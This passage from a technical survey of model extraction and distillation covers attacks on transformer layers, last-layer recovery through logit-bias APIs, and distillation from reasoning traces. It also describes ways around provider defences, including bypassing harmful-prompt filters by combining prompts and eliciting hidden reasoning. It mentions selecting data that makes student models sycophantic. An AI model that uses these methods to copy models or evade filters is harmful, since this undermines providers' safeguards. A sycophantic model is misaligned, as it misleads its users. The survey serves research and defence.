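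The largest block had eight heads and about 1.05 million weights, and the attack used fewer than half as many queries as weights. Even when the block calculated with 16-bit numbers, the copy's outputs were within 1% of the original's. These were artificial blocks, not parts of a trained language model. Zheng and colleagues also report that in November 2026 Lin and colleagues extracted small artificial transformers with several layers, using 128-bit numbers and the final vectors at every position.

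For smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, which have no kinks, Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, use curvature instead. If a neuron computes φ(w · x + b), where φ is the activation, its second derivatives form the matrix

φ″(w · x + b) w wᵀ.

Changing x changes only the number that multiplies the matrix w wᵀ. The network's outputs each combine the matrices of all the neurons in different proportions. The copier can work out each neuron's direction w by comparing several of these combinations.

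In small image-recognition transformers, Hasan and Vassilev used 8,193 queries to one feed-forward network to recover the directions with an average similarity of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. They then fitted the remaining weights with further queries and replaced the original network with the copy. The altered classifier gave the same label as the original on more than 92% of images. Rounding the answers weakened the attack, but taking longer steps between queries largely restored it.

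These attacks need direct access to a layer, which an attacker might have if a company splits a model between several machines. An ordinary customer can submit only tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token in a fixed table that the customer has never seen, then processes the vectors through dozens of layers before returning an answer.

### The last layer of a commercial model

Carlini and colleagues started instead from a language model's last step, where the model multiplies a hidden vector h of d numbers by a matrix E with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product, Eh, is the list of logits.

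A model with 100,000 possible tokens returns 100,000 logits, but it calculates them all from d numbers, where d is the model's width. This restricts the lists of logits it can produce. With a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of 2, for example, all the lists lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. If two prompts give (1, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 1), every other list must be a combination of those two, such as (2, 5, 7), which is twice the first plus the second.

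An attacker can therefore send random prompts and count how many of the resulting lists are independent. This number, the rank of the collection, stops growing when it reaches the model's width. Rounding errors prevent any list from being an exact combination of the others, so the attacker instead calculates singular values, which measure how far the collection extends in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they suddenly become tiny.

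On five of six open models, the attack's estimate of the hidden dimension was exact or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues checked the weights and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The same lists reveal the last layer's matrix E, up to a linear change. Any d independent lists form a matrix EG, where G is an unknown invertible d × d matrix. Replacing E with EG and every hidden vector h with G⁻¹h leaves all the logits unchanged, so the logits alone do not show which version the model uses. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) points out that an outsider can also calculate each prompt's hidden vector, up to the same kind of linear change.

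#### Getting the logits from an API

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities only for the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias could push any token into the top five. Suppose a customer adds 20 to an unlikely token's logit, and the API then reports a log-probability of −0.1 for that token and −15.1 for the token that was originally most likely. The difference is 15, and subtracting the bias of 20 leaves −5, so the unlikely token's true logit is 5 below the other token's.

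Each query can measure four logits this way, so a full list of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. Finding the width takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than d tokens for each prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
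| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Recovering the last layers of ada and babbage therefore cost less than $20 in total. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, so the costs given for those models are upper estimates.

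Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak. They collected almost 6,000 lists from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty answers can make the rank look larger than it is.

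The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its last layer contains about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer. They also saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, because the steps before the last one are not linear.

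Customers can use the leak to check whether a provider has changed its model. Finlayson and colleagues point out that every set of last-layer weights restricts the logits in its own way. If a model's answers change but the restriction stays the same, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new restriction means the last layer has changed.

#### After the APIs changed

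OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One measure Carlini and colleagues had suggested, blocking queries that use both biases and log-probabilities, makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

Hiding the log-probabilities does not stop the attack if customers can still add biases. An attacker can raise a token's bias until that token becomes the model's first choice, and the bias needed shows how far its logit was below the highest one. The best version of this method takes about 3.7 queries per logit. Once the attacker knows which combinations of logits are possible, d logits from a list are enough to calculate the rest. Removing the bias option works better, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full lists without that option.

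Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) report in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that, by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving out log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. They also studied how much more an attacker could learn from complete lists of log-probabilities. Normalisation just before the last layer puts every hidden vector on a sphere, and multiplying by E stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting this ellipsoid to the observed logits would reduce the unknown matrix G to a rotation or reflection.

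Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model with a million weights and a width of 64. The method becomes much more expensive as the width grows. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated it would take 10.8 million lists and cost more than $150,000. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, the queries would cost more than $16 million, and fitting the ellipsoid with their program would take thousands of years.

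It might eventually be possible to recover even the rotation. Providers often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only 16 or 256 values. Carlini and colleagues note that only one choice of G would turn every entry of the recovered matrix into an allowed value. Finding it is NP-hard in general, and some public-key ciphers rely on similar problems, but it might be easier for particular models.

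### A minimum number of tokens for exact recovery

Counting bits gives a limit on every method of extracting a model from its text. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights contains 4 × 10^12 bits. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token it returns carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits.

A copier who receives n tokens can see at most 100,000^n different sequences of answers, and so can arrive at no more than 100,000^n different sets of weights. To be able to recover every possible set, n has to be at least

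4 × 10^12 / 16.6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^11,

or 240 billion tokens. Choosing the prompts cleverly cannot reduce this number, because the copier has only the earlier answers to guide the choice.

At $10 per million tokens, 240 billion tokens would cost $2.4 million, which a large company could afford. But nobody has an efficient method that comes close to this limit. Text is also fairly predictable, so an average token gives the copier much less than 16.6 bits. At one bit per token, the minimum would be 4 trillion tokens. An API that returned all 100,000 logits as 16-bit numbers could reveal up to 1.6 million bits per answer, lowering the minimum to 2.5 million answers.

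The calculation assumes that every possible set of weights is equally likely before the first query, so the copier cannot compress them. Real weights come from training, and someone with the developer's code, data and random seeds could in principle repeat the training and obtain the same weights without any queries. If the developer had only adjusted a public model, the copier would need to recover only the adjustments. Recovering the weights only up to the order of the neurons also reduces the number of bits needed, but by less than a million even for a layer of 50,000 neurons.

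This limit does not apply to approximate copies. A student model with 10 billion 4-bit weights contains 1% as many bits as the teacher, yet it may have many of the same abilities. For some functions, such as the password function, a good approximation requires no queries.

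## Learning a whole language model from its next-word probabilities

Someone copying a language model may only want a program that writes text the way the original does, even if its weights are different. For this purpose, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Theorists usually compare two such distributions by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.01, any test on a single text comes out positive at most one percentage point more often for one model than for the other.

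### Hidden Markov models and conditional queries

The first results of this kind concern hidden Markov models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) traces these models to Claude Shannon's 1951 work. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it outputs a random token and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

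Mossel and Roch proved that learning hidden Markov models from random texts is at least as hard as learning noisy parities, because such a model can generate random bits followed by a noisy parity of them.

Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang got around this obstacle by allowing conditional queries, in which the learner submits the beginning of a text and receives a random continuation, much as a chatbot's customer does. Noisy parities are easy to learn with these queries. Kakade and colleagues' algorithm works only for models that meet a technical condition called high fidelity. Liu and Moitra removed that condition. Both results also cover a larger class, low-rank language models.

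Low rank refers to a table with a row for every beginning h of a given length, a column for every continuation f, and the probability of f given h in each cell. The rank is the number of rows needed to express all the others as weighted sums. A hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S. For example, if a beginning leaves a two-state model with a 70% chance of being in state 1, that beginning's row is 0.7 times the continuation probabilities from state 1 plus 0.3 times those from state 2.

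Liu and Moitra's learner picks a small set of basis beginnings for each length. The rows for these beginnings can be combined to express nearly every other row, with coefficients that are never large. For each basis beginning, the learner stores the next-token probabilities. It also stores the coefficients that express each one-token extension of that beginning in the basis for the next length. The copy can then generate text without querying the original. It keeps the coefficients that express the text so far, uses them to choose the next token, and then updates them.

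The rows are far too long to write down, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 continuations of ten tokens. The learner therefore estimates the rows from sampled continuations, and each update can magnify the resulting errors. If every update doubled the error, an error of one in a million would exceed 1 after 20 tokens.

To prevent this, the copy moves its estimate after every token to the nearest distribution that the basis can express with small coefficients. Liu and Moitra measure nearness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. With this measure, the move never takes the estimate further from any distribution that the basis can express this way, including the true one. Under total variation distance, the move could double the distance to the true distribution.

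With probability at least 1 − η, the algorithm provably produces a copy within total variation distance η of the original. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1/η.

Moitra acknowledges in *Vignettes in Learning Theory I* that modern language models do not have low rank in this sense. Suppose a user asks a model to repeat a string of 100 bits. Each of the 2^100 possible prompts makes a different continuation almost certain, so no row is a linear combination of the others, and the rank is about 2^100.

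### Logit rank

The same task looks much simpler in terms of logits. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the logit for each repeated bit can be a large multiple of the corresponding bit in the prompt. The logits then depend linearly on 100 numbers, so a rank of about 100 is enough.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a table of logits with a row for each prompt h and a column for each pair of a continuation f and a next token z. Each entry is the logit of z after h followed by f, shifted so that the logits of all possible next tokens average zero. A model has logit rank d if no such table has rank above d.

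For example, suppose a model has only two tokens, a and b, and becomes less likely to write a the more often a has appeared. The logit of a is 1 minus the number of a's so far, and the logit of b is the negative of that. The probability of a is then 88% at the start, 50% after one a, and 12% after two. The logits of a are:

| Prompt | Nothing added | a added | aa added |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | −1 |
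| a | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| aa | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The last row is twice the middle row minus the top row. For a prompt with five a's, the row is five times the middle row minus four times the top row, or −4, −5, −6. Two rows determine all the others, so the logit rank is two. The rule fails for probabilities because, in the column "a added", it would give the prompt aa a probability of 2 × 12% − 50%, which is negative.

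A model with low logit rank can also be written as a simple machine with a hidden state. In the example, the state is the pair (1, k), where k is the number of a's so far. Writing a changes it to (1, k + 1), writing b leaves it alone, and the logit of a is 1 − k. In general, the state x is a list of d numbers, and the machine repeats two steps:

- It draws the next token z from the probabilities softmax(Bx).
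- It replaces x with A_z x, where the matrix A_z depends on the token just written.

The matrices may also change with the position in the text. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has this form with d hidden numbers exactly when its logit tables have rank at most d at every position. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues proposed a version of this machine, the input switched affine network, because its workings are easy to interpret.

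The last-layer attack on commercial models also relied on low rank, but only in the logits immediately after a prompt, which correspond to the "nothing added" column. The logits after longer continuations could still vary so freely that the rank of the full table would grow exponentially with the length of the text. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real models have low logit rank.

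### Measurements on real models

Golowich and colleagues tested five open models with 1 to 7 billion weights: two versions of OLMo, a Llama model, a Gemma model and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They cut passages, mostly from Wikipedia, into up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, and paired every prompt with every continuation. For each continuation they recorded the logits of 50 likely next tokens, which gave tables of up to 5 billion entries.

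No table had exactly low rank, so the researchers measured how quickly the singular values shrank. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above ½ for most tables. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo, α was 0.536.

The rank needed for an accurate approximation depends on whether α is above or below ½. The squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of all singular values after the first r. If α is above ½, this sum stays bounded as the table grows, so a fixed rank can achieve any given accuracy. If α is below ½, the required rank grows in proportion to the table's size, which is exponentially large when the table includes all possible texts. An untrained OLMo had an α of 0.374, but low-rank structure appeared early in training.

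The trained models are only just on the favourable side of the threshold. With α = 0.536 and an unlimited table, the error shrinks like r^(−0.036), so halving it would require multiplying the rank by more than 200 million. Golowich and colleagues also note that α tended to fall slightly as the tables grew. A fixed rank may therefore be enough in principle but far too large to use.

In a follow-up paper, Golowich and colleagues measured the error in the form that their learning theorem requires. They drew 4,000 prompts and 4,000 continuations, each 1 to 20 tokens long, from the model OLMo2-1b, and calculated the average absolute error in the logits for ranks from 5 to 500. The error was almost the same when they used only a quarter of the table, which suggests that a much larger table would give a similar error. The error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, multiplying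 the rank by ten reduces the error by about 21%, and halving the error requires multiplying the rank by about 1,000.

### Continuing a prompt by querying other prompts

In the two-token example, someone could generate a continuation of the prompt aa without submitting aa to the model. At each step they would query the model on the prompt a and on the empty prompt, each followed by the text generated so far. Doubling the logits from the a query and subtracting those from the empty-prompt query would give the correct logits for the next token.

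Golowich and colleagues tried this on the 1-billion-weight OLMo, using a procedure they call LINGEN. They shuffled all the tokens among 40,000 short Wikipedia passages to make nonsense prompts. For each of 50 real prompts, they used regression to find a combination of the nonsense prompts' logits that was close to the real prompt's logits, then generated 15 tokens by querying only the nonsense prompts.

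The results clearly depended on information from the real prompts. For a sentence about an Oklahoma radio station, one continuation was "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio". In the version Golowich, Liu and Shetty published in 2026, the total KL divergence from the model's own predictions over the 15 tokens was 4.95. An earlier training checkpoint of the same model scored 6.55, and the model itself scored 17.56 when given only the last five tokens. Fitting the combination using only the logits immediately after each prompt gave a total of 14.41, so the logits after longer continuations contain information that the last-layer attack does not use.

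However, finding the combination required queries on the real prompt, followed by thousands of nonsense continuations. The experiment therefore did not show that someone can learn a model's answer to a prompt without submitting that prompt. Golowich and colleagues suggest calculating the combination on a different model, because the relations between prompts were similar in all the trained models they compared. If that worked, it might let users evade filters that block harmful prompts. *ReFoRM Reading Group* (Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas, April 2026) still listed as an open question whether these combinations transfer from open models to frontier models.

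### An algorithm with a proof

Liu and Moitra's algorithm does not carry over directly to logits, because sampled continuations can miss differences that matter. Suppose the logits of two tokens are (40, 0) after one prompt and (40, 20) after another. The first token is almost certain in both cases, so a learner who sees a million samples would probably notice no difference. But a combination of prompts might divide these logits by 40, which gives (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). The first token's probability is then 73% in the first case and 62% in the second.

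In the follow-up paper, Golowich and colleagues therefore use logit queries, and their learner chooses its test continuations as it goes along:

1. For each position in the text, the learner starts with a small set of test continuations.
2. It samples many beginnings from the model and queries the logits after each beginning followed by each test continuation. From these it selects a few basis beginnings that can express nearly all the others with small coefficients.
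3. It samples new texts from the model and expresses each one, at every position, through the basis.
4. It checks whether these expressions also predict the right logits for freshly sampled continuations. If one fails, the learner adds the failed continuation to its tests and starts again from step 2.
5. When every check succeeds, the learner stores the basis and its logits, and can generate text without further queries.

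The process ends because each failure reveals a direction that the earlier tests did not cover. If the logit rank is d, there are only d independent directions, so at most d failures can occur at each position, up to logarithmic factors.

Coefficients can also grow exponentially in step 3. If the learner updated them one token at a time, each update could multiply them by as much as the number of basis beginnings, so with ten basis beginnings they could reach 10^20 after 20 tokens. Liu and Moitra's adjustment is no longer known to be efficient, because turning logits into probabilities makes the nearest distribution much harder to find.

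The new algorithm instead recalculates the coefficients for all positions together every time it needs a token. It looks for coefficients that are consistent from each position to the next and never exceed a fixed bound, such as 2. These conditions are all linear, so the algorithm can find the coefficients efficiently with linear programming. The choice of basis ensures that a solution almost always exists.

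The resulting theorem also covers models whose logit tables are only close to low rank on average. For texts of T tokens, a vocabulary of V tokens, rank d and a target distance ε, the number of queries is about

T^13 d^4 V^4 / ε^4,

apart from logarithmic factors. This is polynomial but enormous. With T = 100, d = 100, V = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, it comes to 10^50. The formula is an upper bound from the proof, and a practical version might need far fewer queries.

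### How far real models are from the theorem

The more serious difficulty is how accurate the low-rank approximation must be. The theorem requires the average error in the logits to be below about d^(−9.5), where d is the rank, and the limit is even stricter for longer texts and larger vocabularies. The measured error is about d^(−0.1). At rank 500, the limit is about 2 × 10^(−26) and the measured error is about 0.54. Increasing the rank makes the error larger relative to the limit, because the limit falls much faster.

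Golowich and colleagues describe their result as the first complete learning guarantee for a class that plausibly captures modern language models. They say their assumption matches the measurements except for the exponent. But whether the theorem applies depends on the exponent, and at the measured rate it applies to none of the models tested. They do not know whether the limit has to depend on the rank, so a better proof might close much of the gap between the theorem and the measurements. Mehrotra and colleagues also point out this gap and mention parallel work that relaxes the theorem's conditions.

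An algorithm can work where its proof does not apply. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of theirs on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and obtained a copy of rank 4,000. One of the copy's stories introduces a baby bear who was upset, "but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". Another begins with "a big house, where a family lived in the house". The grammar is mostly right, but the stories soon lose coherence. Two short samples can't show how closely the copy's probabilities match the original's.

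The copy can also be much larger than the original. Written as a machine with a hidden state, a model of rank 4,000 can need a matrix of 16 million numbers for each token in its vocabulary, while the original has about 8 million weights in total.

Even so, the measurements show that trained models differ from the functions cryptographers use to defeat learners. Suppose a model reads a 128-bit input and outputs one bit of a pseudorandom function of that input. Pairing 1,000 first halves of the input, as prompts, with 1,000 second halves, as continuations, gives a table of a million answers. These answers must look like coin flips, and a table of coin flips has no accurate low-rank approximation. If this table had one, anyone could calculate its singular values and tell the function from a random one, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

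This comparison suggests that much of a model's ordinary behaviour is learnable, but it does not yield an efficient copy of a frontier model. The tests covered small models and short passages, and they measured average errors. A frontier model's most valuable answers may depend on thousands of tokens of work, and a small error at each token could ruin the result. Mehrotra and colleagues also note that transformers do not have low logit rank in the worst case.

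Some work from 2026 uses the linear structure of log-probabilities without trying to copy a whole model. Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced Logit-Linear Selection, which selects training examples that each contain a preferred and a rejected answer. It measures how much an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic" increases a teacher model's preference for the preferred answer, and keeps the examples with the largest increases. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that even student models unrelated to the teacher became more sycophantic when trained on the selected examples. This fits the finding that different models share many of the same relations between texts.

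### When the API returns only text

Most commercial APIs return text without a full list of logits. The two learning theorems then leave a gap between them:

| | Liu and Moitra | Golowich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What each query returns | A random continuation | The logits of all next tokens |
| What must have low rank | The probabilities | The logits |
| Do modern language models qualify? | No | Only roughly, and not closely enough for the proof |

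A copier can estimate logits from text by submitting the same prompt repeatedly and counting the tokens that come back. But rare tokens take many samples to appear. If the logits range from −λ to λ, the number of samples needed grows like e^(2λ) times the size of the vocabulary. With λ = 10 and 100,000 tokens, that is about 50 trillion samples for a single prompt, even for a rough estimate.

Many APIs let customers choose a temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the model picks a token. At a temperature of 10, logits between −10 and 10 shrink to between −1 and 1, and rare tokens appear much more often. The copier must then multiply the estimated logits by 10. This also multiplies their errors by 10, so reaching the same accuracy takes 100 times as many samples as it would for the smaller logits. The total is still about 74 million samples instead of 50 trillion. Golowich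 and colleagues show that if customers can set the temperature high enough, their theorem holds with only a polynomial increase in the number of queries. A provider can block this method by capping the temperature.

Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn every model of low logit rank from ordinary sampled text alone. Golowich and colleagues explain that a sufficiently accurate algorithm of this kind would solve a problem in learning theory that appears to be open: using membership queries to learn a function that gives only the sign of a weighted sum of a few parities. A logit query can return the sum itself, but if the logits are large, sampled text reveals only the sign.

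Without logits, even checking a finished copy takes many sampled tokens. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives the minimum number needed to estimate the distance between two models to within ε. For texts of n tokens and a vocabulary of K, it is on the order of nK/(ε² log K). With 1,000-token texts, a vocabulary of 100,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 900 million tokens, up to a constant factor.

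Access to logits reduces the resources needed, but the logits that APIs return can be slightly wrong. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can change the logits a model calculates for the same prompt. Golowich and colleagues' theorem holds only if this noise is as small as the error the theorem allows in the low-rank approximation.

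## Distillation through an API and the value of reasoning traces

The learning algorithms for low-rank models start with no information about the model they copy. A company imitating a rival's model, however, usually already has its own language model, which has learned grammar, programming languages and many facts from public text. The company wants to add particular abilities, such as fixing software, and can do so without matching the rival model's probabilities or recovering any of its weights.

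### From prompts to a trained student

The copier first chooses prompts that call for the ability it wants. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt, similar to ones the company had seen many times, in which the user tells Anthropic's model Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt once, but if tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, someone is probably building a training set.

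The copier then collects the answers and discards the bad ones. It can run programs against tests and check mathematical answers against known solutions. Filtering can make the training set more accurate than the teacher. If the teacher solves a problem 60% of the time and its attempts succeed independently, at least one of four attempts will succeed 97% of the time, and the copier can keep only the successful ones.

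The last step is fine-tuning, which continues the student's training on the selected examples. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with tokens y₁, …, y_n, it adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_n | x, y₁, …, y_{n−1})],

where p is the probability the student gives each token after the text before it. The sum is small when the student finds the teacher's answer likely.

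In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, points out in the newsletter Interconnects that commercial APIs do not expose the full set of probabilities. If a teacher gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%, a single answer shows only the word that was sampled. Lambert therefore prefers to call the current practice training on synthetic data, and he considers such data perhaps the most useful everyday tool for improving models.

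The teacher can also help without writing any of the answers the student learns from. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. A copier can ask the teacher to invent the tasks or grade the attempts. Anthropic says the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, prompting it to mark answers against a list of criteria.

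### What the student already knows

In the theorems, a learner must succeed on every member of a class. A distiller only has to copy one particular teacher, and the student model may already have most of the knowledge it needs.

The formula for the number of examples in PAC learning shows how much earlier training can help a student model. A student with 10 billion 4-bit weights has 2^(4 × 10^10) possible settings. The formula gives about 2.8 trillion examples for choosing among all of them with 99% accuracy and 95% confidence. If earlier training had narrowed the choice to 2^1,000 candidates, about 70,000 examples would be enough. Nobody can count the candidates that remain after a real model's pretraining, but experiments confirm that a strong student can learn a lot from few examples.

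Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, began with 59,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace from one of Google's Gemini models. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that existing models could answer, then picked 1,000 from a wide range of subjects, favouring long traces. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these examples and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students.

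| Training examples | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 11 |
| 1,000 chosen by the filters | 15 |
| All 59,000 | 16 |

On a test this short, the difference between 15 and 16 means little. But the filtered set produced nearly all the improvement with less than 2% of the examples. The student had presumably learned most of the necessary mathematics in pretraining, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length before answering.

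DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, also from 2025, shows how much the results of distillation depend on the student model. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on the same set of about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from its own systems. On AIME 2024, the Qwen student with 1.5 billion weights solved 28.9% of problems on an average attempt. The students with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights solved 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that specialised in mathematics, which may have narrowed the gap between small and large students.

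A student can also be too weak to learn well from a strong teacher. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Li and colleagues found that students with up to 3 billion weights often learned more from short traces, or from smaller teachers, than from the long traces of the strongest models. The strongest model is not always the best teacher for larger students either. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on some of the tests they cared about. Lambert mentions many cases where a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

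Busbridge and colleagues (2025) measured these effects more systematically in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They gave the students the teacher's full probabilities, which is more than an API customer gets. Distillation beat ordinary training when the student had limited data and computing power. With enough of both, a student trained directly on the data caught up. Distillation is therefore mainly a way to save resources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, likewise says that a student's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs the copier obtains and the computing power available for training.

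### Learning a circuit one gate at a time

Many examples in these experiments contained a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Such text might be so valuable because, according to learning theory, a learner that can see every step of a computation can learn the steps separately.

Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and 1,000 gates. Each gate reads two values from a pool of at most 1,000, made up of the input bits and the outputs of earlier gates. There are 499,500 ways to pick two values and 16 possible rules for turning two bits into one, so there are about 8 million possibilities for each gate.

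If the learner sees only the final output, it has to find a whole circuit among up to 8,000,000^1,000 (about 10^6,900) combinations of candidates. Large enough circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, so under the usual assumptions no efficient method can learn every circuit from final outputs alone.

Now suppose every example also shows the output of every gate. The learner can try the 8 million candidates for the first gate, keep one that fits all the examples, and then do the same for each remaining gate. In total it considers 8 billion candidates, which is manageable for a computer.

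The same formula gives the number of examples. For the copy to be right on 99% of inputs, it is enough if each of the 1,000 gates is wrong on at most one input in 100,000. For 95% confidence overall, the chance of failing to learn any particular gate must be at most one in 20,000. The learner therefore needs

m = 100,000 × (ln 8,000,000 + ln 20,000) ≈ 100,000 × (15.9 + 9.9) ≈ 2.6 million traces.

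Mistakes do not build up from gate to gate. On at least 99% of inputs, every learned gate gives the right output when it receives the original circuit's values. On such an input, the copy's first gate is right, so the next gate receives the correct values and is also right, and so on through the last gate.

The traces do not reduce the number of examples the learner needs in this calculation. Applying the formula to whole circuits instead of single gates gives about 1.6 million examples, whether or not the learner sees the intermediate values. The final outputs already contain enough information to find an accurate circuit, but the traces make the search feasible.

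Leaving out even a few values makes the search much harder. If two gates feed into a third and the trace includes only the third gate's output, the learner may have to identify all three gates together, from up to 5 × 10^20 combinations. A correct but short summary of a long computation can therefore be much harder to learn from than the full record.

Traces also make noisy parities easy to learn, even though nobody knows how to learn them efficiently from random examples. Suppose the trace shows the running parity after each input bit. When a bit is 1, the running parity changes if and only if that position is in the secret set. If 10% of the values in the trace are wrong at random, comparing two neighbouring values still gives the right answer 82% of the time. For a 100-bit input, a majority vote over about 100 traces is enough to determine which positions are in the set.

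Malach (2023) generalised this idea in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. The paper studies simple models that predict each token from a weighted sum of features of the text so far. Such a model cannot compute most functions in one step, but Malach proved that it can learn any function an efficient program can compute, if the training texts spell out suitable intermediate steps. A function that needs more steps is harder to learn in this sense, even if its final answer is a single bit.

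Each gate in the example had its own rule, whereas a language model applies the same network at every token. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi et al., 2025) studies this case. If there are N possible rules and the model applies one of them T times, the number of examples needed depends on ln N and not on T, because that one rule determines the whole computation.

Joshi and colleagues also show that learning is sometimes feasible only when the learner sees the steps. In one of their cases, the rule outputs 1 when a weighted sum of earlier bits exceeds a threshold. Each step in a complete trace gives a linear inequality on the weights, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy them all. Learning from the final answers alone is infeasible under a cryptographic assumption.

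A commercial model's reasoning trace is not a complete record of this kind. It omits the billions of operations the model performs for each token, and it can skip steps or describe them wrongly. But a pretrained student doesn't need every operation recorded. It can already take many small steps by itself, so the trace only has to break the work into steps small enough for it to learn.

### Full traces and summaries

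In October 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of student models trained on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and used it to argue for protecting Claude's reasoning. According to Xu Chao (许) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"), the student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified when trained on full traces and 71.8% when trained on summarised ones.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a solution counts if it passes the project's tests. The scores correspond to 402 and 359 problems, a difference of 43. If the two sets of 500 results were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 14 problems, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. A second training run could still have given somewhat different scores.

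The result agrees with the theory, but it does not show that finer steps explain the whole difference. A full trace is longer than its summary, so a student trained on full traces is also trained on more text than one given the same number of summaries. Separating these effects would require training both students on equal amounts of text.

The two scores also do not show how much either student gained, because that depends on the student's score before this training. If it was 70%, training on the summaries added almost nothing to the score on this test, and the full traces were responsible for nearly all the gain. If it was 40%, the summaries provided almost four fifths of the gain, so a copier could still get most of the benefit from a provider that showed only summaries.

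OpenAI reported a similar result the next month in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), the student models learned programming and defensive security tasks. Those that received exact traces did better than those that received high-level summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning, although longer reinforcement learning might have removed the advantage. Both companies sell access to models whose exact reasoning they try to protect, so they have an interest in showing that this reasoning is valuable.

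#### Getting reasoning from a model that hides it

Copiers have looked for ways around such restrictions. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The resulting explanation is plausible but may differ from Claude's original hidden trace.

A student may not need a trace that shows how the teacher actually found its answer. Many different circuits compute the same function, and a trace of any one of them is enough to learn it. Similarly, a correct derivation can teach a student to solve a problem even if the teacher found its answer another way. However, an invented explanation can leave out the false starts and corrections in a real trace, which may be part of what makes real traces useful.

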